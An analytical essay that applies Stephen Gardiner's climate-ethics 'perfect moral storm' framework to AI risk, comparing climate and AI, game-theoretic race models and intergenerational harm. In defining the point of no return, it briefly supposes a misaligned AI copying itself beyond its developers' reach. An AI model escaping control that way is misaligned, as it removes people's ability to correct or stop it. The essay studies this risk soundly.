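# The perfect moral storm: a framework from climate ethics applied to AI risk

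## The climate framework and what applying it to AI involves

A perfect moral storm is a convergence of independent problems that threatens people's ability to act ethically. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) used the phrase in *A Perfect Moral Storm* to describe climate change. Climate policy raises hard ethical questions, such as where to set a ceiling on global emissions, how to share out those emissions, and how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. Gardiner sets these questions aside. He argues that even if people could answer them, the peculiar features of climate change would still make it hard to act on the answers, and would make people very prone to deceive themselves about their failure to act.

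Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence describe a predicament that sounds similar. They say that rival companies and states press ahead because none wants to fall behind, that people who have no say would share in any disaster, and that governments have few ways to restrain everyone at once. Gardiner broke the climate problem into parts, and we can check whether the resemblance is more than superficial by looking for the same parts in AI. One reason for doubt is that a few organisations build the most capable AI systems, whereas nearly everyone contributes to greenhouse gas emissions. Another is that an AI catastrophe might strike the people who built the system that caused it.

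### What makes a storm perfect

Gardiner defines a perfect storm as an unusual convergence of independently harmful factors likely to cause substantial, possibly catastrophic, damage. He took the image from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing vessel caught in three bad storms at once. His analysis grew out of his objections to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Gardiner (2026) recalls in *We Never Had Paris* that he traced the treaty's central flaw to the underlying structure of the climate problem.

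The factors in a perfect moral storm are independently harmful, so removing one leaves the rest in place, and they can also make one another worse because they converge. A danger with only one such factor, however grave, does not qualify. Calling AI a perfect moral storm therefore requires finding several of these factors and showing that they interact.

Gardiner derives two of his storms from the same three characteristics of the climate problem:

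- *Dispersion of causes and effects*: distance in space or time separates those who cause a harm from those who suffer it.
- *Fragmentation of agency*: many agents cause the harm, and no common structure of decision unites them.
- *Institutional inadequacy*: no institution can make those agents restrain themselves together.

### Across space: the global storm

Considered across space, these characteristics produce the global storm, the collective-action problem among actors who live at the same time in different places. In a collective-action problem, every member of a group would be better off if they all held back, but each has a reason not to. For example, all the fishing crews in a bay do better if everyone limits the catch, but any single crew does better still by ignoring the limit.

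Greenhouse gases emitted in one country affect the climate in every other, so the emitter bears only part of the damage. Analysts often model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, yet all do worse when all defect. The accepted remedy is a system of enforceable sanctions, which Garrett Hardin, who popularized the phrase "tragedy of the commons", called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". A national government can impose such a system on its own citizens, but no world government exists to impose one on countries.

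Gardiner regards this diagnosis as comparatively good news. If every country would gain from an effective treaty, self-interest alone should lead them to sign one, and countries that already deal with each other over trade and security have other ways to reward cooperation. But he lists three features of climate change that make agreement harder.

One obstacle is scientific uncertainty, particularly about what will happen to individual countries. A government that does not know how badly its own territory will suffer may wonder whether warming would benefit it, or at least hurt it less than its rivals. Economic dependence is another obstacle. Existing economies run on fossil fuels, so deep cuts threaten powerful interests and ordinary habits. The costs of acting look large and definite while the harm from inaction looks vague, and Gardiner thinks this favours the status quo. A third obstacle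 is unequal vulnerability. The richer nations have produced most of the emissions, but the poorer ones are likely to suffer the worst effects and have little power to hold the rich to account.

### Across time: the intergenerational storm

Gardiner thinks the same three characteristics cause more serious trouble across time. In the intergenerational storm, one generation takes the benefits and later ones bear the harm. Carbon dioxide makes this possible because it stays in the air for so long. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives a figure of 5 to 200 years, which Gardiner cites but considers misleading. He prefers David Archer's estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and about 7 per cent after a hundred thousand.

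The warming people observe at any moment comes mostly from earlier emissions. By 2000, when the temperature had risen by 0.6°C, past emissions had already committed the planet to at least another 0.5°C. This delay makes it hard for voters to connect causes with effects, and by the time they do, much more change is on its way. Democratic politicians often plan only as far as the next election, so they have little reason to act on harm that will arrive decades after they leave office.

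Fragmentation also gets worse across generations. Countries could in principle join together and act as a single agent, but generations that never coexist cannot, and they cannot set up a court or police force that all of them would answer to. If governments favour their present citizens over future ones, the living keep the cheap energy and their successors inherit the risk. Those successors face the same incentives when they come to power. Gardiner models this in idealised form as the Pure Intergenerational Problem, in which generations do not overlap and each gains by passing burdens on to later ones.

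In his view this intergenerational problem dominates the global one in the climate case. That judgement matters a good deal for AI. If the worst harm from AI would come within the lifetimes of those who build it, the comparison might be weakest at exactly the point that Gardiner considers most important. (The inference is not Gardiner's, whose subject is climate.)

### Weak theories, moral corruption and later additions

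The theoretical storm is that existing moral and political theories deal poorly with long-term, uncertain and global problems. Gardiner's examples include fairness between generations and the standing of people whose existence depends on their predecessors' decisions.

Together the storms encourage moral corruption, Gardiner's term for the self-serving distortion of how people understand a moral problem. It takes many forms, including distraction and hypocrisy, all of which are easier to hide when the problem is complicated.

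Gardiner has added to the list since 2006. *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2013), a response to critics of his later book, names an ecological storm alongside the others. By 2026 he described climate change as a problem that is global and intergenerational, crosses species boundaries, and arises where both theories and institutions are weak. Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, counts four storms in this version: the global, the intergenerational, the ecological, and one that is both institutional and theoretical. Weak institutions, which in the 2006 version helped to produce the global and intergenerational storms, now belong to a separate storm. The change probably makes little difference for AI, except that it is far from obvious what an ecological storm would be in that case, since most of the worry about an AI catastrophe concerns human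 beings.

Gardiner does not claim that the analysis is complete, and Fritsch thinks it omits something important, which he calls economic corruption. Fritsch argues that firms competing for profit push costs onto nature and the future, and that states find it hard to stop them because they depend on private investment. His evidence comes from energy markets, but the point could apply more strongly to AI, where the main agents are companies, than to Gardiner's global storm, where they are countries.

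Wapner (2013) reviewed *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the 2011 book that grew out of the article. He praised its explanation of why action is so hard, but was less convinced by the hope behind it, that people who understand the obstacles will find a way round them. He thought no practical effort then under way was large enough to bring emissions down to a safe level.

### Three terms from the AI side

*Misaligned AI* means an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A minor example is a customer-service program that learns to close complaints without resolving them. In the catastrophic case, a far more capable system would pursue an unintended goal on a large scale, and people could no longer correct it or switch it off.

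A *frontier developer* is an organisation that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. The membership changes, but the group has been small. An editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review (dated 2022 but published well after that) opens with commitments that the leaders of seven American companies announced in July 2023. It describes the seven as the American firms driving innovation in AI.

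The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can avert or undo a catastrophe. It can come before the harm. *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (Gardiner 2022) describes how people in the early twenty-first century could commit the planet to the melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which would raise the sea by up to fifteen metres over the following centuries. People living in Florida or coastal China in 2200 or 2400 would suffer from a decision they had no power to reverse.

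A similar gap could exist for AI, though probably a shorter one. If a misaligned system copied itself beyond its developers' reach, for example, the point of no return might pass before the system had hurt anyone. Two lags are therefore worth asking about, the time from the cause to the point of no return and the time from there to the harm.

### Climate and AI, feature by feature

The table below compares the two problems. Its rows on causes and delay cover dispersion in space and in time, the row on agents covers fragmentation, and the last three rows cover the features that Gardiner says aggravate the global storm. The climate column follows his 2006 article. The AI column has no such source, so its entries are inferences from the general character of the technology, and evidence could overturn any of them. "Disputed" means either that informed people disagree or that the answer depends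 on the kind of AI harm.

| Feature | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of causes | Emissions from any place affect the climate everywhere | Similar: a system that runs in one country could harm people in any other |
| Delay of harm | The full effects of emissions arrive decades or centuries later | Different: the harm may come within the lifetimes of those who build the systems |
| Number of agents | A vast number of individuals and institutions cause the problem | Different: few organisations build the most capable systems |
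| Institutions | No effective global body can enforce cuts | Similar: no global body can make every developer and state hold back |
| Scientific uncertainty | The size of the effects is uncertain, especially for single countries | Disputed: experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all |
| Economic dependence | Fossil energy supports existing economies | Disputed: economies ran without advanced AI until recently, but investment and use are growing |
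| Unequal vulnerability | Rich nations have emitted most, and poor nations face the worst effects | Disputed: a loss of control could strike rich and poor alike, while lesser harms might not |

Gardiner does not give the rows equal weight, so counting them would be a poor way to reach a verdict. Delay matters most to him, and it is one of the two rows where AI looks clearly different.

The climate entries can also be challenged. Fritsch reports an objection by the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who points out that renewable energy has become cheaper than fossil fuel. If so, the present generation may no longer lose more than it gains by cutting emissions, and the conflict between generations weakens. Fritsch replies that investors seek profit, that cheaper energy is not necessarily more profitable, and that emissions have risen since the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Whoever is right about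 energy, a change in technology can alter the structure of the problem. The same could happen with AI if safer systems turned out to be cheaper or more useful than dangerous ones.

The delay before the harm arrives is not entirely fixed either. In a note to the 2006 article, Gardiner concedes that abrupt climate change, in which the climate shifts suddenly instead of warming gradually, complicates his claim that the harm falls mainly on later people, but he does not think it undermines the claim.

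### How far Gardiner thinks the model reaches

Gardiner has long held that climate change is not the only perfect moral storm. The introduction to his 2011 book includes a short section titled "The Wider Relevance of the Model", and in 2013 he referred to "other perfect storms in the future".

His 2022 essay is more specific but covers only one component of the framework, the tyranny of the contemporary. This is his term for the standing threat that each generation exploits its power over later ones. Gardiner finds impure forms of it in climate change, nuclear proliferation, nuclear waste and intensive agriculture. He suspects that opportunities for it are increasing, because each generation has more influence than the last over the basic prospects of its successors. He therefore wants permanent global institutions with a broad remit to protect future people, and says the case for them does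 not depend on climate change or any other single issue. He adds that extensive research into existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects, is fairly recent and may not develop as fast as the risks do.

Gardiner's list of examples does not include AI. It could easily be added, but the existing examples differ considerably from one another. Nuclear waste resembles carbon dioxide in that the benefit comes early and the burden lasts for a very long time. Nuclear proliferation looks like a closer match for AI, since a limited number of states build the weapons and the worst harm could come within hours and kill the builders along with everyone else. Perhaps, then, Gardiner does not regard slow harm as essential. Or he may have in mind the arsenals that one generation leaves to the next, in which case the example gives less support for adding AI to the list.

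Gardiner's more recent *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a 2026 reply to critics, reads more narrowly. It recommends his analysis as a good place to start on climate and on other "global, intergenerational and environmental challenges". An AI catastrophe would certainly be global, but it would not be environmental in the ordinary sense, and whether it would be intergenerational is one of the things in question. Gardiner also argues that his analysis was a bold hypothesis which events could have refuted, and that a quarter of a century of climate diplomacy has borne it out. Even if he is right, that record covers a single problem, so it gives only weak support to predictions about a technology with different features.

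One of the objections Gardiner was answering would support the wider claim. Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, in a commentary that shares the title *We never had Paris*, agree that the Paris Agreement is highly deficient but dislike the metaphor. They say a perfect storm is a freak event, so the phrase implies that with ordinary luck, countries would have managed to cooperate. They think Gardiner is describing business as usual in global diplomacy. If they are right, we should expect at least the global storm to recur whenever a danger crosses borders, and so to arise with AI too. But the framework would then explain less about what makes climate change or AI unusual.

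### Existing work on AI

Very little published work applies the framework to AI, and none seems to examine whether each of Gardiner's storms holds there. Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, comes closest, with a definition that echoes Gardiner's, but his three problems are the opacity of AI systems, people's excessive trust in them and the difficulty of assigning responsibility. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing the moral alignment of AI agents, lists Gardiner's book among its references but has a different purpose. Most of the case for or against the comparison therefore has to come from AI research that was not written with the framework in mind.

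In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo take a different route to connecting AI with future generations. They aim to join two documents that UN member states adopted in September 2024: a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact that covers the governance of AI. Gardiner would probably ask for much more. In 2022 he judged proposals for a UN special envoy or high commissioner for future generations "woefully inadequate" to the scale of the challenges, though he allowed that they might serve as interim measures.

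## Game theory of rivalry among states and AI developers

A situation has to meet two conditions to count as a prisoner's dilemma, so calling the global storm one is a claim that could turn out false. Gardiner states the conditions for a group of agents who are each deciding whether to pollute:

- *PD1*: It is collectively rational to cooperate. Each agent likes the outcome in which everyone cuts pollution better than the outcome in which nobody does.
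- *PD2*: It is individually rational not to cut one's own pollution. Each agent who is free to choose prefers not to, whatever the others do.

An agent who would cut pollution once she trusted the others to cut theirs does not satisfy PD2, which must hold "whatever the others do." Her problem is a lack of trust, and reassurance could solve it. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about whether PD2 is true of the racers.

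A tragedy of the commons is a prisoner's dilemma over a shared resource, and Hardin's mutual coercion works by making PD2 false. If the fishing crews in a bay set a fine larger than the profit from an extra catch, each crew does better by keeping to the limit, and all of them have a reason to vote for the fine because of PD1.

Uncertainty about national costs weakens PD1. A government that hopes to gain from warming has no clear preference for universal restraint, and one that expects to suffer less than its neighbours can hold out for a smaller share of the cost. Because vulnerability is unequal, the countries most at risk have little to bargain with. Gardiner adds that rich countries run a "moral risk" by acting at all, because once they accept international norms on climate, others may ask what the same norms imply about global poverty and human rights.

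PD1 can fail for AI too. A company or state that expects the benefits of advanced AI to outweigh the dangers does not want everyone to hold back. It is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable treaty to restrain development would give it nothing it wants.

### How the number of actors matters

An example with invented numbers shows how both of Gardiner's conditions can hold. Suppose 200 actors can each gain 10 from an activity that does 100 in harm, shared equally among them. Each actor bears only 0.5 of the harm it causes, so it is 9.5 better off proceeding, whatever the others do. But if all 200 proceed, each gains 10 and bears 100 in harm, which leaves it 90 worse off than if none had proceeded.

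If N is 5, an actor's own share of the harm is 20. Proceeding would leave it 10 worse off, so it holds back out of self-interest, without a treaty. At N = 10, the gain equals the actor's share of the harm, and above that number self-interest favors proceeding. On this arithmetic, the small number of frontier developers favors restraint.

Rivalry can be modelled as a further loss of 15 for any actor that holds back while a rival goes ahead. An actor that expects the other four to proceed will suffer 80 from their activity whatever it does. It ends up at −90 if it joins them and −95 if it holds back, so it joins them, and so do the rest. Concentration had removed the dilemma, but rivalry brings back the bad outcome that the 200 actors reached.

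Unlike the 200, the five actors can sustain universal restraint once they reach it. If nobody proceeds, nobody falls behind, and an actor that proceeded alone would lose 10. Each will hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other four will all do the same. If those four decide independently, each must be about 76 per cent likely to hold back to reach that threshold, so even a small group needs a fair amount of trust.

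PD2 is restored in full only if leading brings a gain as well as sparing the leader a loss. If an actor that goes ahead alone gains an extra 15, it nets 5, and proceeding is the better choice whatever the others do. Fear of falling behind and hope of getting ahead therefore produce different games, though both can end in a race.

The example also assumes that the harm falls only on the actors. Five companies could endanger billions of people, and if the harm of 100 fell evenly on all of humanity, each company's share would be close to nothing. Having few developers therefore encourages care only when they cannot escape the harm themselves.

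### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams competing to create the first transformative AI. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, which the modellers draw at random from between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
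3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
5. A team that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

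In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium is easiest to derive when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so this raises the team's expected payoff by *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

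Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the last case the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. With a lead of *Δ* it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Putting *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

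| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of *μ*, so these percentages illustrate a pattern and aren't forecasts. Extra teams usually raise the risk, and more enmity never lowers it. Two bitter rivals who can see each other's capabilities run nearly the same risk (42 per cent) as five milder ones (45 per cent), so a race with few teams can still be dangerous when enmity is high.

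Knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing everybody's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and *μ* are both low, but the comparison depends on the model's other settings.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams would usually help. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and would require making the new teams forget what they knew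 about each other.

### When developers cooperate

The race model does not include promises, regulators or second chances. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would let companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety. They use "cooperation" to mean that companies keep investing an acceptable amount in safety while competing on everything else.

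Companies already have some reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue and governments impose rules. Askell and colleagues think these pressures keep drug companies, for example, from competing by cutting safety, but expect the pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm may fall on third parties, and a company cannot pay damages larger than its assets. If being first is also valuable, each company has a reason to cut safety work, and each cut gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

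They describe one company's decision with four payoffs and a probability. Let *a* be what it gets if both it and its rival cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and the rival defects, *c* if it defects and the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the chance, in its own estimate, that the rival will cooperate. The company should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes make cooperation more likely by raising the left side or lowering the right: more trust (*p*), larger shared gains from cooperation (*a*), smaller losses from cooperating when the other side cheats (*b*), smaller gains from cheating (*c*) and worse results when everyone cheats (*d*). Fines and lawsuits lower *c* and *d*. A close contest raises *c*, because a small shortcut could decide who leads.

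Transparency can raise *p*. Askell and colleagues want companies to show one another what they intend and whether they are keeping to an agreement. This differs from the knowledge found to be dangerous in the race model, where teams learn how capable their rivals are. In practice, though, an inspection to check compliance could easily reveal capabilities too.

Repetition also encourages cooperation, because a company that breaks an agreement this year will face the same rivals next year, and they can retaliate. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-shot examples make people too pessimistic. AI development may have no finish line, only a continuing struggle to stay ahead, which would mean many rounds. But they concede that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round. Their whole analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which they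 accept may not exist.

Two examples of self-regulation suggest that Hardin was right about the need for enforcement. The American nuclear power industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which generally has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry, possibly because a government regulator that can impose sanctions backs the nuclear scheme.

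### Is AI a harder case than climate?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, is pessimistic about whether repeated dealings will help rivals cooperate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. According to the post, most global dilemmas get easier with time. Overfishing, for example, eventually becomes unprofitable for everyone, so the reward for cheating shrinks. The parties also meet again and can punish cheats, and everyone can see the damage. The post argues that the same pressures should eventually make countries prefer joint emissions cuts to free riding.

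AGI would lack all three sources of relief. Using an AI system does not deplete it, and an early lead may grow. The first developer to succeed could shut the others out, leaving no second round. Outsiders also can't easily see a lead in capabilities or a decline in a rival's safety culture. The post ranks the outcomes for each player from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Racing alone scores 4, joint restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and restraint while the other races 1. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so PD2 holds, and time does not change this.

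The post is too optimistic about climate. Its long-run payoffs are based on the assumption that the player who pollutes today will still be there to suffer for it. That assumption is largely false, which is why the intergenerational storm arises. Gardiner even warns that a worsening climate could set off something like an arms race between generations instead of driving them towards a solution. AI might be an easier problem than climate in this respect.

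How an AI race turns out depends largely on whether it has only one round. According to the post, the most pessimistic models assume it does. If developers instead release a long series of systems, some failures will become visible before the worst one, and companies will have chances to reward and punish each other.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, because they also offered a huge advantage to whoever was ahead, and states still managed partial restraint. *Why AGI is not like climate change* replies that a state can strike back after a nuclear attack, but might be unable to after losing the race to a controllable superintelligence. Nuclear tests can also be detected from a distance, while methods for verifying AI development are still largely speculative. Diplomats had decades to build nuclear agreements and may have only years for AI.

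Near its end, the post concedes that racing alone scores 4 only if the winner can control what it builds. If racing makes a loss of control likely, winning is worth closer to 1 and the game becomes a stag hunt, which undermines much of the title's claim.

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, each hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes all of them. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare. Each hunter does best to hunt whatever the others are hunting, so both outcomes are stable. PD1 holds, since everyone prefers the stag, but PD2 does not. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. The five rivals who feared falling behind, but had no prize for leading, were in a stag hunt.

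Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler argued in a commentary on Gardiner's 2011 book that he had neglected the stag hunt. As Gardiner reports their case, countries may be stuck with weak climate policies that are individually rational, even though all of them would prefer a stable arrangement with strong ones. They thought the prisoner's dilemma helps explain how cooperation lasts once it exists, and the stag hunt helps explain how it starts. They also criticized him for seeking a single game to represent the whole climate problem when different games could help explain different parts.

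Gardiner replied that he already uses several models, one for each storm that needs one. But two games with incompatible payoffs cannot both describe the same part of a problem, so an analyst has to choose between them. There are at least 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, and they may not all match a feature of the climate.

He also questioned whether present policies are the hare in the stag hunt. If governments care mainly about their present citizens, weak agreements may be what they want, in which case they have already caught their stag. If they gave proper weight to later generations, they might find the danger so serious that strong action was the only rational course. Their situation would then be closer to a game called harmony, in which self-interest and the common interest agree and nobody needs reassurance that others will cooperate.

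This seems a good reply for climate change, provided that Gardiner is right about whom governments serve. But the first half of it depends on a gap between those who decide and those who suffer. Gardiner himself allows that the stag hunt might become relevant if we could assume the intergenerational storm away. An AI catastrophe within the lifetimes of today's leaders would close much of that gap, so his objection has less force against a stag hunt model of AI. (Again, the inference is not his.)

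Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar model in a different way, starting from the premises of people who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

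Katzke and Futerman argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control. Even a system that stayed under control would give the people running it enough power at home to threaten democracy. A rational state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race and race only if it expects others to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

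Their argument works best against opponents who accept both premises. Most of it doesn't apply to a government that expects AI to bring gradual military gains, or that thinks its rivals won't notice what it is doing. They also believe inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which makes them far more optimistic about verification than the 2025 post.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

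In the 2013 race model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction and models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does damage *C* to both states, and *C* can exceed 1.

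Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a contest where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and capability counts for much more than luck. If a state considers catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, it races even when its rival pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in a world they call preemption. Above about 8.9 times, a state pauses even when its rival races, which they call safe harmony. In between, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. This is a stag hunt, in a world they call trust.

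Lower stakes help by reducing the thresholds, which drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if *W* falls to 0.7. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because states that are unsure of winning have less reason to take risks.

In a fourth world, subversion, the states are unequal. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It would pause, even against a racing rival, once it considered catastrophe about 1.4 times as bad as winning was good. The laggard would keep racing until that ratio reached about 3.6, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Carl Shulman, who helped build the 2013 model, raised a practical version of this worry in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* He argued that if the United States slowed down without a firm agreement,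 its rivals would close the gap, and everyone would have less slack for safety when the most dangerous systems arrived.

A government that believed the 15 per cent figure, and thought extinction much worse than losing a contest, could hardly put *C* below 1.6. If governments race anyway, they may distrust each other, or they may not believe the figure. The two causes call for different responses, because inspections can reduce distrust but do little to restrain a government that sees no danger.

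The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. A state that pauses can still win the race, though at a disadvantage, so the pause resembles a slow and perfectly safe project more than a true moratorium. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they include only two players and one round, and they expect extra players to shrink the range in which a pause is rational. They also treat each state as a single agent, although parties within it compete for office. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

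### A fight over who pays

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger would object to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt because both games treat countries as the players. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, a 2020 article on climate politics, they argued that free riding explains little of what governments do. Governments have adopted and abandoned climate policies with little regard to what other countries were doing. They saw the important conflict as one within each country, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that would lose, such as coal mine owners.

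Defenders of the older model can reply that PD2 predicts this indifference to others, since it says each country prefers to pollute whatever the rest do. But if PD2 were true of every country, none would make costly cuts on its own, and some have. The domestic conflict can also exist alongside the international one. Gardiner already counts resistance from vested interests among the things that make the global storm worse.

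One can tell the two accounts apart by asking what a government would do if it knew its rivals would hold back. If free riding or mistrust is the obstacle, a credible treaty changes the government's behaviour, or at least its reasons. If the obstacle is a domestic group that would lose money, the government still fails to act, and the remedy is to compensate that group or defeat it politically.

With AI, much of the loss from a slowdown would fall on investors, staff who own shares, chip suppliers and customers waiting for better products. The benefit of a lower risk would be spread across everyone else. This could easily lead to a fight over who bears the losses, which is close to what Fritsch says about firms and states in energy markets. Rivalry between companies in one country differs from rivalry between countries because the companies have a government above them. In his comment under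 *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, Shulman noted that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies from racing negligently. Governments can therefore use Hardin's coercion on companies, and if one fails to do so, the politics of who bears the losses is a likely explanation.

Between states, the stag hunt seems a better model than the prisoner's dilemma for the danger of losing control, because no state that recognizes the danger would want to build an AI that would destroy it. If leaders believe they could win the race and stay in control, the prisoner's dilemma applies again. Rivalry among states can also interact with rivalry among companies. Askell and colleagues observe that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead governments to compete for them, and a company that wants to avoid regulation at home can point to the rival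 abroad.

### Does sharing the danger make developers careful?

The people who build a misaligned AI might be among its first victims, whereas a coal company's directors can expect to die before the worst effects of their emissions arrive. This suggests that AI developers have a reason for care that polluters lack, and that competition may not push them as far as the race models imply. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) extend the point to powerful nations, arguing that racing is not even in a nation's own interest because its advocates underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

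Biological weapons are a possible precedent. They are relatively likely to infect whoever uses them, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes the argument that this helps explain why states have rarely used them, despite a weak treaty. But the same passage describes how research on such weapons can release pathogens that harm people far beyond the laboratory. If so, the risk to users deterred states from using these weapons more reliably than from developing them, and with AI the danger may lie in development itself.

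TIME's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would. The essay uses the analogy to argue that going slowly could be the best choice for each individual. The analogy also shows how people who fully share a danger can still talk themselves into running.

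The 2013 model supports the less comforting reading. In it, a disaster is worth nothing to the team that causes it, yet teams still cut corners because each weighs only the risk it adds. That added risk shrinks as rivals become more reckless. Suppose that five projects each have an independent 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the other four go ahead, the chance of survival is already down to 24 per cent, and the fifth project lowers it to 17 per cent. By going ahead, the fifth project's managers reduce their own chance of survival by 7 percentage points, compared with 30 if theirs were the only project.

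If developers are trapped in this way, they should welcome rules that bind all of them at once. If they oppose such rules, the more likely explanation is that PD1 does not hold for them, and that they think the risk is worth taking even without rivals.

A developer also bears only a small share of the total danger. A director who cared only about her own survival would count human extinction as one death, her own, and might accept a small chance of it in return for great wealth or a longer life. Everyone else would bear the same risk without the same reward, including future generations who might never be born.

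## Models of harm passed to later generations, and the effect of AI's speed

A director who cares only about her own life has some reason to avoid a disaster that would kill her, but none if she expects to be dead before it happens. The usual climate version of the prisoner's dilemma leaves this problem out, because it assumes that every country looks after both its present and future citizens. Gardiner thinks real governments favour the people alive now. If he is right, a treaty that every country obeyed could still leave later generations badly off.

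### The Pure Intergenerational Problem

To isolate the conflict between generations, Gardiner imagines that they never overlap. Two claims then define the Pure Intergenerational Problem, and they are close relatives of PD1 and PD2:

- *PIP1*: Cooperation is collectively rational for most generations. If they all limit pollution, almost every generation does better by its own lights than if they all overpollute.
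- *PIP2*: It is individually rational for every generation not to cooperate. Each one that has the power to choose prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

The word "almost" excludes the first generation, which inherits no pollution and so would lose something and gain nothing from universal restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone has a reason to vote for enforced restraint, but here the first generation, which has to act first, would vote against it. Once the first generation has polluted, the second suffers whatever it does, so it has no selfish reason to restrain itself either, and the same is true of the third.

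PIP2 is also harder to change than PD2. Countries can agree on fines, at least in principle, but a generation can't fine its dead predecessors or bargain with people who don't exist yet. Gardiner thinks this makes the problem worse than a prisoner's dilemma, and he dislikes the label "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma". In 2013 he remarked that one might as well call the harmony game a friendly prisoner's dilemma. He accepts that the overlap between real generations complicates the problem but doesn't think it solves it.

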